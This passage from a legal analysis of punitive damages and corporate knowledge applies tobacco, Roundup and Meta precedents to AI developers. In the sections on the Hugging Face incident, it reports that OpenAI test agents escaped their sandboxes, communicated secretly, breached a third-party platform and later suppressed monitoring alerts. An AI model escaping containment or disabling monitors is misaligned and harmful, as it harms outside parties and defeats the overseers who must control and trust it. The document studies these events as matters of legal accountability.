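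Smith, in dissent, would have allowed a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of only 1 to 1. He argued that the majority had confused two meanings of malice. Under California law, malice includes conscious disregard of other people's safety, but under *State Farm* courts consider whether there was *intentional* malice, trickery or deceit, and Smith saw no evidence of any of these. He also thought that the $5 million in compensation, nearly all of it for suffering rather than financial loss, already included some punishment.

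Smith was right about malice. If conscious disregard counted as deceit, courts would use the same evidence to answer two of the five questions, and almost every plaintiff who qualified for punitive damages in California would have proved both. But the majority could justify a ratio above 1 to 1 without the deceit factor, because Hardeman had cancer and Monsanto had declined to investigate a risk that its own expert had raised.

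### Studies that Monsanto knew were invalid

Alva and Alberta Pilliod sprayed Roundup on their properties for about thirty years, and both developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A jury awarded them more than $55 million in compensation and $1 billion each in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the compensation to about $11.2 million for Alberta and $6.1 million for Alva, and set punitive damages at four times those sums. In *Pilliod v. Monsanto Co.* (2021), two of the three judges on the California Court of Appeal panel affirmed the trial judge's decision.

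The Pilliods had stronger evidence on one point, the cancer studies Monsanto had given the EPA to win approval for Roundup. The studies came from a laboratory called Industrial Bio-Test and turned out to be invalid. The appeals court concluded that Monsanto already knew this when the Pilliods started spraying Roundup in the early 1980s. Monsanto later repeated the studies.

The jurors also heard how Monsanto had responded to bad news. When a 1983 study found tumors in mice, the company hired a pathologist to persuade the EPA that glyphosate had not caused them, and it never did a new mouse study that the agency requested. After Parry's second report, William Heydens, who led the company's product safety strategy, wrote, "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests." He wanted to find an expert who was more comfortable with glyphosate and could influence regulators. Monsanto did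 not give Parry's reports to the EPA. Its scientists also wrote sections of research articles for outside experts to edit and sign.

Alberta testified that she thought Roundup was safe because television commercials showed people spraying it in shorts and without gloves. She told her husband it was like sugar water. Her testimony linked Monsanto's commercials to the way the couple used the product, as Williams's remark about television had done for cigarettes.

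The majority described the harm as the result of malice and did not say whether Monsanto had also deceived the Pilliods. Justice Richman, who dissented on the amount, saw no evidence that Monsanto used trickery or deceit, hid a study from regulators, or believed Roundup caused cancer. He accepted that some punishment was due but leaned toward a ratio of 1 to 1. He noted that Monsanto already faced two large punitive awards for much the same conduct. The majority answered that the company did not claim to have paid either and was still selling Roundup without a cancer warning.

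Those two awards went to Hardeman and to Johnson, whose Roundup case was the first to reach trial. Johnson's jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Two reductions cut that to about $10.3 million, equal to his compensation, even though Nelson thought the evidence of Monsanto's reprehensibility was probably stronger in Johnson's case than in Hardeman's. Across the three cases, the strength of the evidence about what Monsanto knew does not explain the ratios well. The judges who allowed about 4 to 1 may simply have chosen the figure that the Supreme Court had described as close to the limit.

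### Hiding a danger and avoiding knowledge of it

Philip Morris deceived people by denying that smoking caused cancer when it knew that it did. On the evidence in *Hardeman*, Monsanto suspected that Roundup might cause cancer and chose not to find out, so it disregarded people's safety rather than hiding a known danger from them. Monsanto was still punished, but this difference was one of the main reasons Chhabria gave for cutting Hardeman's award by almost three quarters.

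The invalid studies in *Pilliod* fall between the two. A company that knows its evidence of safety is worthless may not know that the product is dangerous. But if it tells customers that studies have shown the product to be safe, it is lying about the studies, even if the product turns out to be harmless.

A company that avoids testing can therefore still commit fraud, depending on what it tells people. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot encourages self-harm in long conversations, and cancels the tests that would show whether it does. If the developer says nothing about testing, it has been reckless. If it advertises that it has "found no evidence" of the problem, that claim is a half-truth, because a parent would assume the developer had looked for some. Now suppose the developer runs the tests, and an engineer later discovers that a software error marked most of the failures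 as passes. If the developer keeps quoting the old score, it is acting much like a company that relies on studies it knows are invalid.

Sometimes a company does both. Philip Morris told smokers that the question needed more research while the industry's research council avoided it. The promise of research was part of the deceit because it implied that the answer was still unknown. Emails such as Heydens's can help a plaintiff prove this, since a manager who explains why a test should not go ahead often reveals what he expects it to find. But a manager may also have an innocent reason to oppose a test, such as cost. A Monsanto toxicologist testified that a long-term animal study of the full product was unnecessary because scientists had already tested glyphosate at higher concentrations and the other ingredients raised no safety concerns.

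### Meta and YouTube

Recent verdicts against social media companies are closer to AI in subject, but appeals courts have not yet decided whether to uphold them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

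Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. The companies appealed in July, according to 650 KENI's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury held them liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Because California allows punitive damages for malice or oppression as well as fraud, the verdict does not establish that either company lied. With punitive and compensatory damages at a ratio of 1 to 1, the companies would have little reason to complain that the punitive damages were out of proportion to the harm.

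In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's child-safety suit against Meta imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that the jury found Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to take measures to protect its youngest users.

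A second New Mexico suit, about privacy, shows more clearly how Meta's public promises differed from what it knew internally. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Mathew identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many of them by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. He found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. For example, after a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, it promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about two apps out of thousands. In a private email about a change to privacy settings, Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to adjust them "but obviously don't encourage it".

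The $25 billion is a civil penalty, so no one compared it with any user's loss. The jury counted almost 43.9 million violations, and New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 for each, or nearly $220 billion in all. Mathew reduced the amount to about $570 per violation. Meta's lawyer argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. That argument did not prevent the penalty, but a private plaintiff would have to answer it to connect her injury with the deceit.

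An appeals court could easily cut the $25 billion. Meta says it will appeal and is confident of winning. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the suit an attempt to tax speech, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The company argues that a fine of this size would breach the state and federal constitutions. It had asked Mathew for no more than $3.45 billion. During the summer, it paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 other states and two territories.

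### Deceit, injury or the size of the loss?

| Case | Evidence of what the company knew | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Fate on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams* | Knew smoking caused disease and denied it for decades | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Upheld in Oregon; U.S. Supreme Court never ruled on the size |
| *Boerner* | Court called the conduct "highly reprehensible" | $4.0 million | $15 million, then cut | About 1 to 1 | Eighth Circuit made the cut |
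| Berger | Concealed the hazards of smoking for fifty years | $6.25 million | $20.7 million | 3.3 to 1 | Upheld |
| *Hardeman* | Knew Roundup might cause cancer; avoided tests | $5.3 million | $75 million, cut to $20 million | 3.8 to 1 | Cut award upheld, 2 to 1 |
| *Pilliod* (Alberta) | Also knew that safety studies were invalid | $11.2 million | $1 billion, cut to $44.8 million | 4 to 1 | Cut award upheld, 2 to 1 |
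| *Pilliod* (Alva) | Same | $6.1 million | $1 billion, cut to $24.6 million | 4 to 1 | Cut award upheld, 2 to 1 |
| *Johnson* | Probably stronger than in *Hardeman* | $10.3 million | $250 million, cut to $10.3 million | 1 to 1 | Appeals court made the final cut |
| *K.G.M.* | Liability for addictive design, not for a lie | $3 million | $3 million | 1 to 1 | Appeal pending |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* (child safety) | Hid the extent of mental health harms | None | None; $375 million in civil penalties | None | Judge later added $567 million |

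Physical injury cannot explain why the ratios differ among the tobacco and Roundup cases, because all of those plaintiffs sued over serious illness. Physical injury does seem to affect the ratio when the compensation is already large. In *State Farm*, where false assurances caused only financial and emotional harm, the Supreme Court suggested a ratio of about 1 to 1. Hardeman received punitive damages of nearly four times his compensation without proof that Monsanto had hidden a known danger.

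The best evidence that deceit matters comes from *Williams*, where the jury considered the same death under negligence and fraud claims and awarded punitive damages only for fraud. Deceit may not fully explain the difference. The jurors found Williams half responsible for his losses under the negligence claim, which may have made them less inclined to punish Philip Morris for negligence. They may also have seen no reason to punish the company twice. But if they had been punishing the company only for the death, it would be hard to explain why they assigned the whole sum to the fraud claim.

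Reviewing judges also treat concealment as a reason to allow a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Judges Chhabria and Nelson both mentioned the absence of concealment when they rejected $75 million for Hardeman. Yet Berger, who had proof of a fifty-year conspiracy, received a slightly lower ratio than Hardeman. This may be partly because the Eleventh Circuit had to decide only whether $20.7 million was too much, not how much more it would have accepted.

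The amount of compensation probably explains more of the difference than either deceit or injury. Williams's compensation was under $1 million, and the Florida estate that kept an award of 11 to 1 had received only about $43,000. Gillette pointed out that Williams's financial losses were small only because he died soon after his diagnosis, before running up large medical bills. With $8 million in compensation, the same punitive award would have been about 10 to 1. So physical injury helps to justify a ratio above 1 to 1, and deceit one above 4 to 1, but a court is unlikely to go much further unless the compensation is small.

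### An illustration with $40 million in compensation

Suppose an AI system that controls medication pumps in a hospital gives a patient a massive overdose that causes permanent brain damage. A jury orders the developer to pay $40 million in compensation plus punitive damages. The ratios of punitive damages to compensation show only what a reviewing court might allow.

| Ratio | Punitive damages | Total with compensation |
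|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $40 million | $80 million |
| 3.8 to 1 | $152 million | $192 million |
| 9 to 1 | $360 million | $400 million |

A court would probably limit punitive damages to $40 million if the developer had ignored early signs of trouble but told the hospital nothing false, and experts still disagreed about whether the system was dangerous. It might do the same despite worse conduct, as the court did in *Boerner*, because $40 million in compensation is already very substantial. If much of that compensation was for suffering rather than medical care, the developer could argue, as Smith did for Monsanto, that it already included some punishment.

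To reach $152 million, the patient would need findings like those in *Hardeman*. For example, the developer's engineers might have warned that the system sometimes misread a patient's weight and asked for a trial on real hospital records, and managers might have refused to run the trial and tried to discredit a doctor who had raised the same concern. The developer would then have chosen to leave patients exposed to a risk of serious injury, though it would not have hidden a known danger, because nobody had confirmed the fault. Proving that the developer also relied on a safety study it knew was invalid, as in *Pilliod*, would help the patient but might not raise the ratio much.

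An award of $360 million would require facts closer to those in *Williams*. The developer's own tests would have to show that the system regularly gave dangerous overdoses, and its executives would have to know this and tell hospitals the opposite. The patient would also need evidence that the hospital bought or kept the system because of that assurance. A long campaign of denial would strengthen the case, as would a criminal statute that covered the same conduct.

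Even with all of that evidence, $360 million would be vulnerable on appeal. It is more than four times the punitive award in *Williams*, and the patient's compensation is almost fifty times as large as the compensation in that case. *Benavides*, which involves similar compensation, is still on appeal. In Florida, the usual cap of three times compensation would limit her punitive award to $120 million. The cap would rise to four times, or $160 million, if she proved that the developer's policy-making managers actually knew of the danger and that the developer acted solely for unreasonable financial gain. Proof that the developer specifically intended to harm her would remove the cap. In a state without a cap, proof of a deliberate lie would give her a good argument for more than $40 million and perhaps for more than $152 million, but these cases offer little support for an award of nine times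 a loss this large.

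## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

In the hospital example, the patient could seek the largest award only if the developer's executives knew about the overdoses and told hospitals the opposite. In a large company, the people who know of a danger are often not the people who make its public statements. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a chatbot gives harmful advice to users with eating disorders, and a press officer who has never seen the results announces that the chatbot is safe for these users. The researcher has said nothing to the public, and the press officer believes the announcement. An employer normally must compensate people for wrongs its staff commit at work, but here it is hard to name an employee who committed fraud.

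### Imputation and collective knowledge

Courts could treat the researcher's knowledge as the company's, which lawyers call imputation. They could instead require proof that someone who took part in the announcement knew it was false. Or they could combine what different employees knew, even if none of them understood the whole danger. Under this theory of collective knowledge, a court could find that a company knew its chatbot was dangerous if one engineer knew it recommended extreme diets and another knew that many users had eating disorders.

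Federal judges have argued about these approaches mainly in investor suits. In the Sixth Circuit's *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014), the judges reviewed the debate and found fault with both extremes. If any employee's knowledge counted, a company could be liable for a statement about a product because a junior employee in another country knew it was false. But if only the speaker's knowledge counted, managers could protect the company by keeping employees in different departments from sharing information. Pooling employees' knowledge would remove that incentive, but it could make a company liable for fraud when its employees had only communicated poorly.

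Even courts that reject pooling usually look beyond the person who spoke. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit considered the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, and those who supplied information or language for it. The law firm Cooley calls the part about supplying information the key addition, because it covers an official whose false information others innocently repeat. Under that rule, the researcher's knowledge could count if they had helped prepare the announcement.

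### Pooled knowledge in *United States v. Philip Morris*

In a case separate from *Williams*, the federal government sued Philip Morris and other cigarette makers under racketeering law. The case did not involve punitive damages, but the government had to prove that the companies specifically intended to defraud smokers. The companies complained that the trial judge had compared their public statements with what their staff collectively knew, without finding that any employee meant to deceive.

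The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington, said that a company "only acts and wills by virtue of its employees", so judges had to consider the individuals who made, ordered or approved each statement. The court was "dubious" about collective intent but did not rule on it, because the trial judge had also found that senior executives knew their statements were false. It quoted an earlier decision under which a court can add together facts that several employees knew, but the intent to deceive must belong to particular people.

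The government had direct evidence against some executives. In a 1971 television interview, Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the company's research chief had told him otherwise two years earlier.

For most of the statements, the trial judge inferred what executives knew from common knowledge inside the companies. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. The appeals court approved this kind of inference. If a company's research repeatedly shows that smoking is addictive, employees accept the finding in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly denies it, a judge or jury may infer an intent to defraud without proof that the memos reached that executive. The court added that such widespread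 knowledge showed at least reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for liability.

A plaintiff can use what the staff knew as evidence of what an executive knew, even where a court refuses to treat the staff's combined knowledge as the company's. An AI developer's records would seldom be as damning as decades of tobacco research. A three-week-old test result known to five people proves little about what the chief executive knew. But if evaluators kept finding the same failure and managers changed the launch plan because of it, jurors could reasonably doubt an executive who claimed never to have heard of the failure.

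### The surgical gown and other investor suits

In the Second Circuit's *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), an investor sued Kimberly-Clark and a former subsidiary over a surgical gown for staff treating patients with diseases such as Ebola. The companies had claimed the highest protection rating for the gown, although it had failed several quality tests. Three employees, including the president of the healthcare division, had testified in a California consumer case that the problems were well known inside the companies. The jury in that case found that the companies had intentionally misled consumers.

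The investor still lost. The judges saw "no connective tissue" between the three employees and the statements to investors. The employees had no intent to deceive, since they had tried to raise the alarm. Senior officers who ignored their warnings might have acted fraudulently, but the investor had not shown that any of them did. One employee said that presentations about the failures went to the chief executive, then admitted that he had only assumed so. The investor's argument that the gown was a key product that senior managers must have known about was also not enough.

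The Second Circuit left open an exception for especially dramatic falsehoods. It cited a Seventh Circuit decision in which the judges imagined General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none. Someone who approved that announcement must have known it was false, even if investors could not name the person. Few safety claims would be so obviously false to everyone involved.

*Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (Hou, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes the ruling as a powerful tool for corporate defendants. It may help them less against an injured user of an AI product. The court noted that the people whose intent matters in a consumer case may differ from those in an investor case. Product and marketing staff, who often write the claims customers read, may also be closer to the test results than the officers who sign financial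 reports.

The Sixth Circuit's test in *Omnicare* more closely fits how a developer produces a system card. (The Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision came in a different investor suit.) Judges consider the knowledge of anyone who made, authorized, prepared or reviewed the statement, supplied information for it, or suggested leaving something out. They also consider the knowledge of directors and senior managers who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the false statement afterward.

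In the Omnicare case, an investor alleged that the company had claimed to comply with Medicare and Medicaid rules although its audits had found fraud. The judges imputed to the company the knowledge of the vice-president who ran the audits, since he had allegedly supplied information for its filings or reviewed them. They did not impute the knowledge of the chief operating officer, who had ordered one audit but was not alleged to have seen its results or worked on the filings. They dismissed the suit anyway, because the vice-president's knowledge did not show that Omnicare meant to deceive anyone.

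Two years later, the same court considered an executive at General Cable who knew of theft and accounting errors in Brazil. He had sent his division's figures to headquarters, but investors did not allege that he drafted, reviewed or approved the company's public statements. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), the judges imputed his knowledge to General Cable but not his recklessness. That result is hard to reconcile with a test that covers anyone who supplied information. If an evaluator only sends results to the people writing a system card, the evaluator's state of mind may therefore not count as the company's.

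### Managing agents in California

Even after proving that a company committed fraud, a plaintiff in California must meet a separate condition to win punitive damages. Under section 3294(b) of the Civil Code, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or ratified the oppression, fraud or malice, or have known that an employee was unfit and employed him in conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. California courts have long considered it unfair to punish an employer for a wrong in which it took no part, even if it has to pay compensation.

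The California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999) concerned Thomas White, an assistant manager at a convenience store. He testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing, and the zone manager, Lorraine Salla, fired him the same day, saying he had taken a soda without paying. A jury awarded White $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

Justice Chin wrote that a managing agent must have substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough, because companies would then face punitive damages in most employment disputes. Salla qualified because she managed eight stores and at least 65 employees, and her superiors had left most of the responsibility to her. The court upheld the award.

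The court applied a demanding test generously. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, described Salla as in effect a local supervisor. He argued that a company should not escape punishment by adopting a proper written policy and then letting lower-level staff ignore it. He cited an earlier case about a badly repaired tire, in which a plant manager knew of the damage but did not follow the company's repair standards. Mosk thought the manager had thereby created his own policy. A manager who released an AI model after skipping tests required by the developer's safety framework would be in much the same position.

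Other California courts have been stricter. Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court, 11 Cal. App. 5th 1255 (2017)* (2017) reports that, in a suit over a truck collision, an appeals court held that a fleet manager was not a managing agent because she could not set or change corporate policy. Horvitz & Levy explains that corporate policy means formal policies that affect a substantial part of a company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. By that definition, the executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to release would probably qualify as a managing agent, but a researcher who tests it would not.

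The managing agent also has to know about the wrongdoing. In another case that Horvitz & Levy describes, a managing agent named Boland made the final decision to fire an employee on his subordinates' recommendation. The appeals court threw out the punitive damages because nothing showed that Boland knew of any malice on their part. A plaintiff therefore cannot combine a junior employee's guilty knowledge with a senior manager's authority. Knowledge also matters for ratification, which means approving a wrong after someone else has committed it. The Restatement passage quoted in *White* refers to approval "with full knowledge of the act and the way in which it was done". An executive who praised a system card without knowing that it was false would not have ratified the lie.

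### Willful blindness

These rules seem to reward executives who avoid learning about problems. The main legal response is the doctrine of willful blindness, under which courts often treat a person as knowing something if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

An executive is willfully blind if he suspects that a model will fail a test and orders staff to cancel it so that nobody can say he knew. Willful blindness requires suspicion followed by a deliberate choice not to find out, so it doesn't cover an executive who never thought to ask about the test, even if a competent person would have asked. An instruction to keep results out of email would therefore be much better evidence of willful blindness than the mere absence of results from the executive's inbox.

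California lawmakers drew a similar line in section 3294(b), choosing "conscious disregard" over "reckless" so that an employer would not face punitive damages merely for failing to research a job applicant's background. But it is less clear that willful blindness satisfies California's definition of fraud, which refers to a fact known to the defendant. If a court required actual knowledge, the plaintiff could still argue that avoiding the truth showed conscious disregard of safety, a form of malice.

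The press officer in the chatbot example could commit ordinary fraud by announcing "our tests found no problems" without asking whether anyone had run tests. The company would then owe compensation, but probably not punitive damages in California, because a press officer rarely sets corporate policy.

### Three hypothetical cases

In a hypothetical case, a California developer's AI system decides how urgently to send ambulances. The system mistakes some strokes for minor complaints, and a patient suffers brain damage because an ambulance comes too late. In each version below, the ambulance service relied on any safety claims the developer made.

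In one version, the developer's evaluation team reports that the system rated 31 of 200 simulated strokes as not urgent. The vice-president who sets the rules for releasing models reads the report and removes the result from the system card. The developer publishes the card with the statement that the system "performed well in emergency testing". This would support a finding of deceit, because the person who approved the statement knew about the result and chose to leave it out. The vice-president is probably a managing agent, so the patient could seek punitive damages.

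The result would change if a junior analyst had deleted the failures before the vice-president saw them. The analyst's deceit might make the developer liable for compensation, but section 3294(b) would normally prevent punitive damages unless a managing agent knew of the deceit or later approved it. If the figures had been lost by accident between two teams, the developer would have been negligent at most.

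In another version, the developer's monitoring software detects that stroke patients are waiting too long and sends an alert to a mailbox that nobody reads. On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the alert alone does not give the company knowledge, because a company knows and intends things only through people. The alert would not support a finding of deceit or recklessness, although failing to check the mailbox may well have been negligent.

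A manager who switched off the alerts after reading several would have consciously disregarded the danger. If the developer had advertised that its staff reviewed every alert, an executive who knew that nobody did would have lied about the monitoring, even without knowing what any alert contained.

In a third version, the head of safety tells the chief executive that the system is missing strokes and asks for a month to fix it. The chief executive refuses because a competitor is about to launch, and the developer releases the system without making any claim about strokes. These facts would support a finding of recklessness but not deceit, because the chief executive knew of a serious danger and accepted it but did not tell the ambulance service anything false. The developer might still face punitive damages for malice if the jury also found the decision despicable. The chief executive is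 an officer of the company, so the decision would satisfy section 3294(b).

If the chief executive then assured the ambulance service that the safety team had raised no concerns, that would also be deceit. But overruling a warning is not always reckless. If two stroke specialists had examined the results and persuaded the chief executive that the simulated calls were unrealistic, going ahead could be an honest mistake. The chief executive would still take a risk by calling the system safe without mentioning the disagreement. A buyer would probably expect to hear about an objection from the head of safety, unlike one from the junior attorney in Justice Kagan's example.

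## What are AI developers accused of hiding, and on what evidence?

The ambulance example assumed that the vice-president had read the report and that the analyst had deleted the failures. People suing real AI developers have to prove facts like these, and many have seen few of the companies' internal records. They rely mostly on press interviews, testimony from another lawsuit, and the companies' own published reports.

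OpenAI is the main target. Plaintiffs accuse it of describing its testing as closely supervised when it was not, and of calling ChatGPT safe, especially for teenagers, while knowing of serious dangers.

| Suit | Public assurance | What the developer allegedly knew | Developer's reply | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI (November 2026) | It monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | Its safeguards were too weak to contain the models | The suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified | Civil penalties, restitution, surrender of profits, court-ordered changes |
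| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman (June 2026) | ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, and staff had warned about rushed testing | It has built protections for children (said in October of similar suits) | Civil penalties, damages, punitive damages |
| Eight other states (October 2026) | ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | The company was undermining safety for profit | It has built protections for children and will keep improving them | Relief under state consumer protection laws |
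| Private suits against OpenAI in California | ChatGPT was fit for the public to use | Staff had warned that one model was manipulative | It keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to distress | Compensation and punitive damages |
| Garcia v. Character.AI (2024) | The app was suitable for young users | Google had thought similar technology unsafe to release | It takes users' safety seriously and has added protections | Damages; settled |

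### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers with restricted access to the outside world. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the trouble came from a model OpenAI had built for internal research.

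According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceit. He alleges that the company repeatedly told the public it had robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to hold its models, and said it ran experimental sessions under constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but deliberately left out safeguards it uses in released products and kept testing despite evidence that the remaining safeguards were inadequate.

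Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. If the company saw the signs, ignored them and kept promising contained testing, it was lying or at least indifferent to the truth, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless. The wording is sensible for a state that has seen few of the records, but it means Bonta could prove the allegation without proving deceit.

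### Who at OpenAI knew?

The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

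In early July the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an investigation, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests then resumed, and the agents soon escaped again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage had not realized that agents were secretly communicating with one another, or how much that mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The legal problem is again divided knowledge. One team had seen agents reach the internet, other people decided to continue the tests, and perhaps a third group wrote the public assurances. A private plaintiff suing for fraud would need to show that someone involved in the assurances knew what the first team had seen, or that the news had spread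 widely enough inside OpenAI for a jury to infer that they knew.

Whether an assurance was honest also depends on when the developer made it. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first reached the internet on May 26. A promise of contained testing made in April could have been honest, but by mid-June the same promise would have contradicted what one of OpenAI's teams had observed.

Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Dated messages between the two companies should show which contacted the other first. If OpenAI gave investigators and the public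 different versions, that would hurt its credibility, but it would not show that its earlier assurances were false.

The two sides agree that OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products. OpenAI says it needed to do this to learn what the models could do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup. An automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Those findings should reassure ChatGPT's customers, but they also suggest that OpenAI could have tested the models more safely. This is evidence of disregard for safety, but it would be evidence of deceit only if OpenAI had said it used these protections during testing.

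### OpenAI's reply and California's remedy

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also said that every major lab faces the same challenge, and there is some support for this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Like Tesla's compliance with industry standards, this could help OpenAI rebut a charge of recklessness, but not one of deceit.

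Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts applying it consider whether a practice is likely to deceive the public, so the state can win without proving common-law fraud or an intent to lie. His other claim, public nuisance, does not require deceit.

Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If both named defendants were held responsible for every violation, the penalties would total $400,000 for 80 losses of control, or $5 billion for a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance.

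Hugging Face or one of its customers could sue for punitive damages, but they would have difficulty with the deceit factor. In the boiler example, the manager installed the agent because he believed the developer's false claim. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so the agents could have attacked Hugging Face whether or not anyone believed OpenAI's assurances. A private plaintiff would do better to argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known danger, and the late-May sighting would be central to that argument.

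### Does publishing incidents disprove concealment?

OpenAI's disclosures are good evidence that it did not try to conceal the attack itself. It first disclosed its role on July 21, one day after its investigators made the connection. On August 26, it published a report that described the missed warnings in detail and called the attack a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

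This evidence of candor is weaker than it looks, however, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on July 16, and OpenAI may have expected someone to trace it to OpenAI. By the time the full report appeared, 15 state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The report may still have been candid, but OpenAI published it under pressure. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

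OpenAI published nothing about the late-May sighting at the time. Its openness in August shows how it behaved after the attack, but a fraud claim would depend on what it knew when it made the earlier assurances. The judge in *Benavides* reasoned similarly when she kept Tesla's handling of the crash data out of the question of punishment. A jury might still treat prompt disclosure as a sign of good faith, much as the Supreme Court gave BMW credit for having no record of deliberate lies.

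The number of other incidents is more awkward for OpenAI. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

That gap does not by itself prove deceit. OpenAI may have thought some incidents too minor to publish, or may still have been investigating them. It also gave the number to the state, although Bonta complains that it withheld details. If OpenAI implied that the 27 incidents it published were a complete list, it misled the public with a half-truth. If it called them examples, the omission would be much easier to defend, unless the unpublished incidents were worse than the published ones.

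Some later findings are hard to describe as concealed, because OpenAI disclosed them itself. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The following month, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both as evidence of danger. After these disclosures, OpenAI could not plausibly claim not to know about the problems if it promised constant oversight without mentioning them.

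### Florida's claim about teenagers

Florida's suit is closer to an ordinary fraud action than the other state cases are. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) compares OpenAI's marketing with reports of what ChatGPT has told its users. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health care, running a farm and fixing cars, and assured parents in a LinkedIn post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Uthmeier says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

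OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery. The claim about teenagers is more specific, and a parent could reasonably take it to mean that ChatGPT has working protections that are on by default. OpenAI could argue that by saying "helps", it did not promise complete safety.

The state has several kinds of evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could be dangerous. One is a 2023 technical report in which the company acknowledged that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. The report is excellent evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, but it does little to show concealment because OpenAI published it. Few parents would have read the report, so a court would have to decide whether its admission corrected the impression they got from an advertisement.

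In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that ChatGPT had given researchers posing as teenagers detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting and self-harm, often after a brief warning. Florida's lawyers found the LinkedIn claim still online on June 1, 2026. By then, OpenAI would have trouble saying that nobody had told it of the problem. It could reply that the parental controls it introduced in September 2025 had made the claim true. Uthmeier says those controls work only if a family chooses to link the parent's and child's accounts, which is a fair objection to the words "by default".

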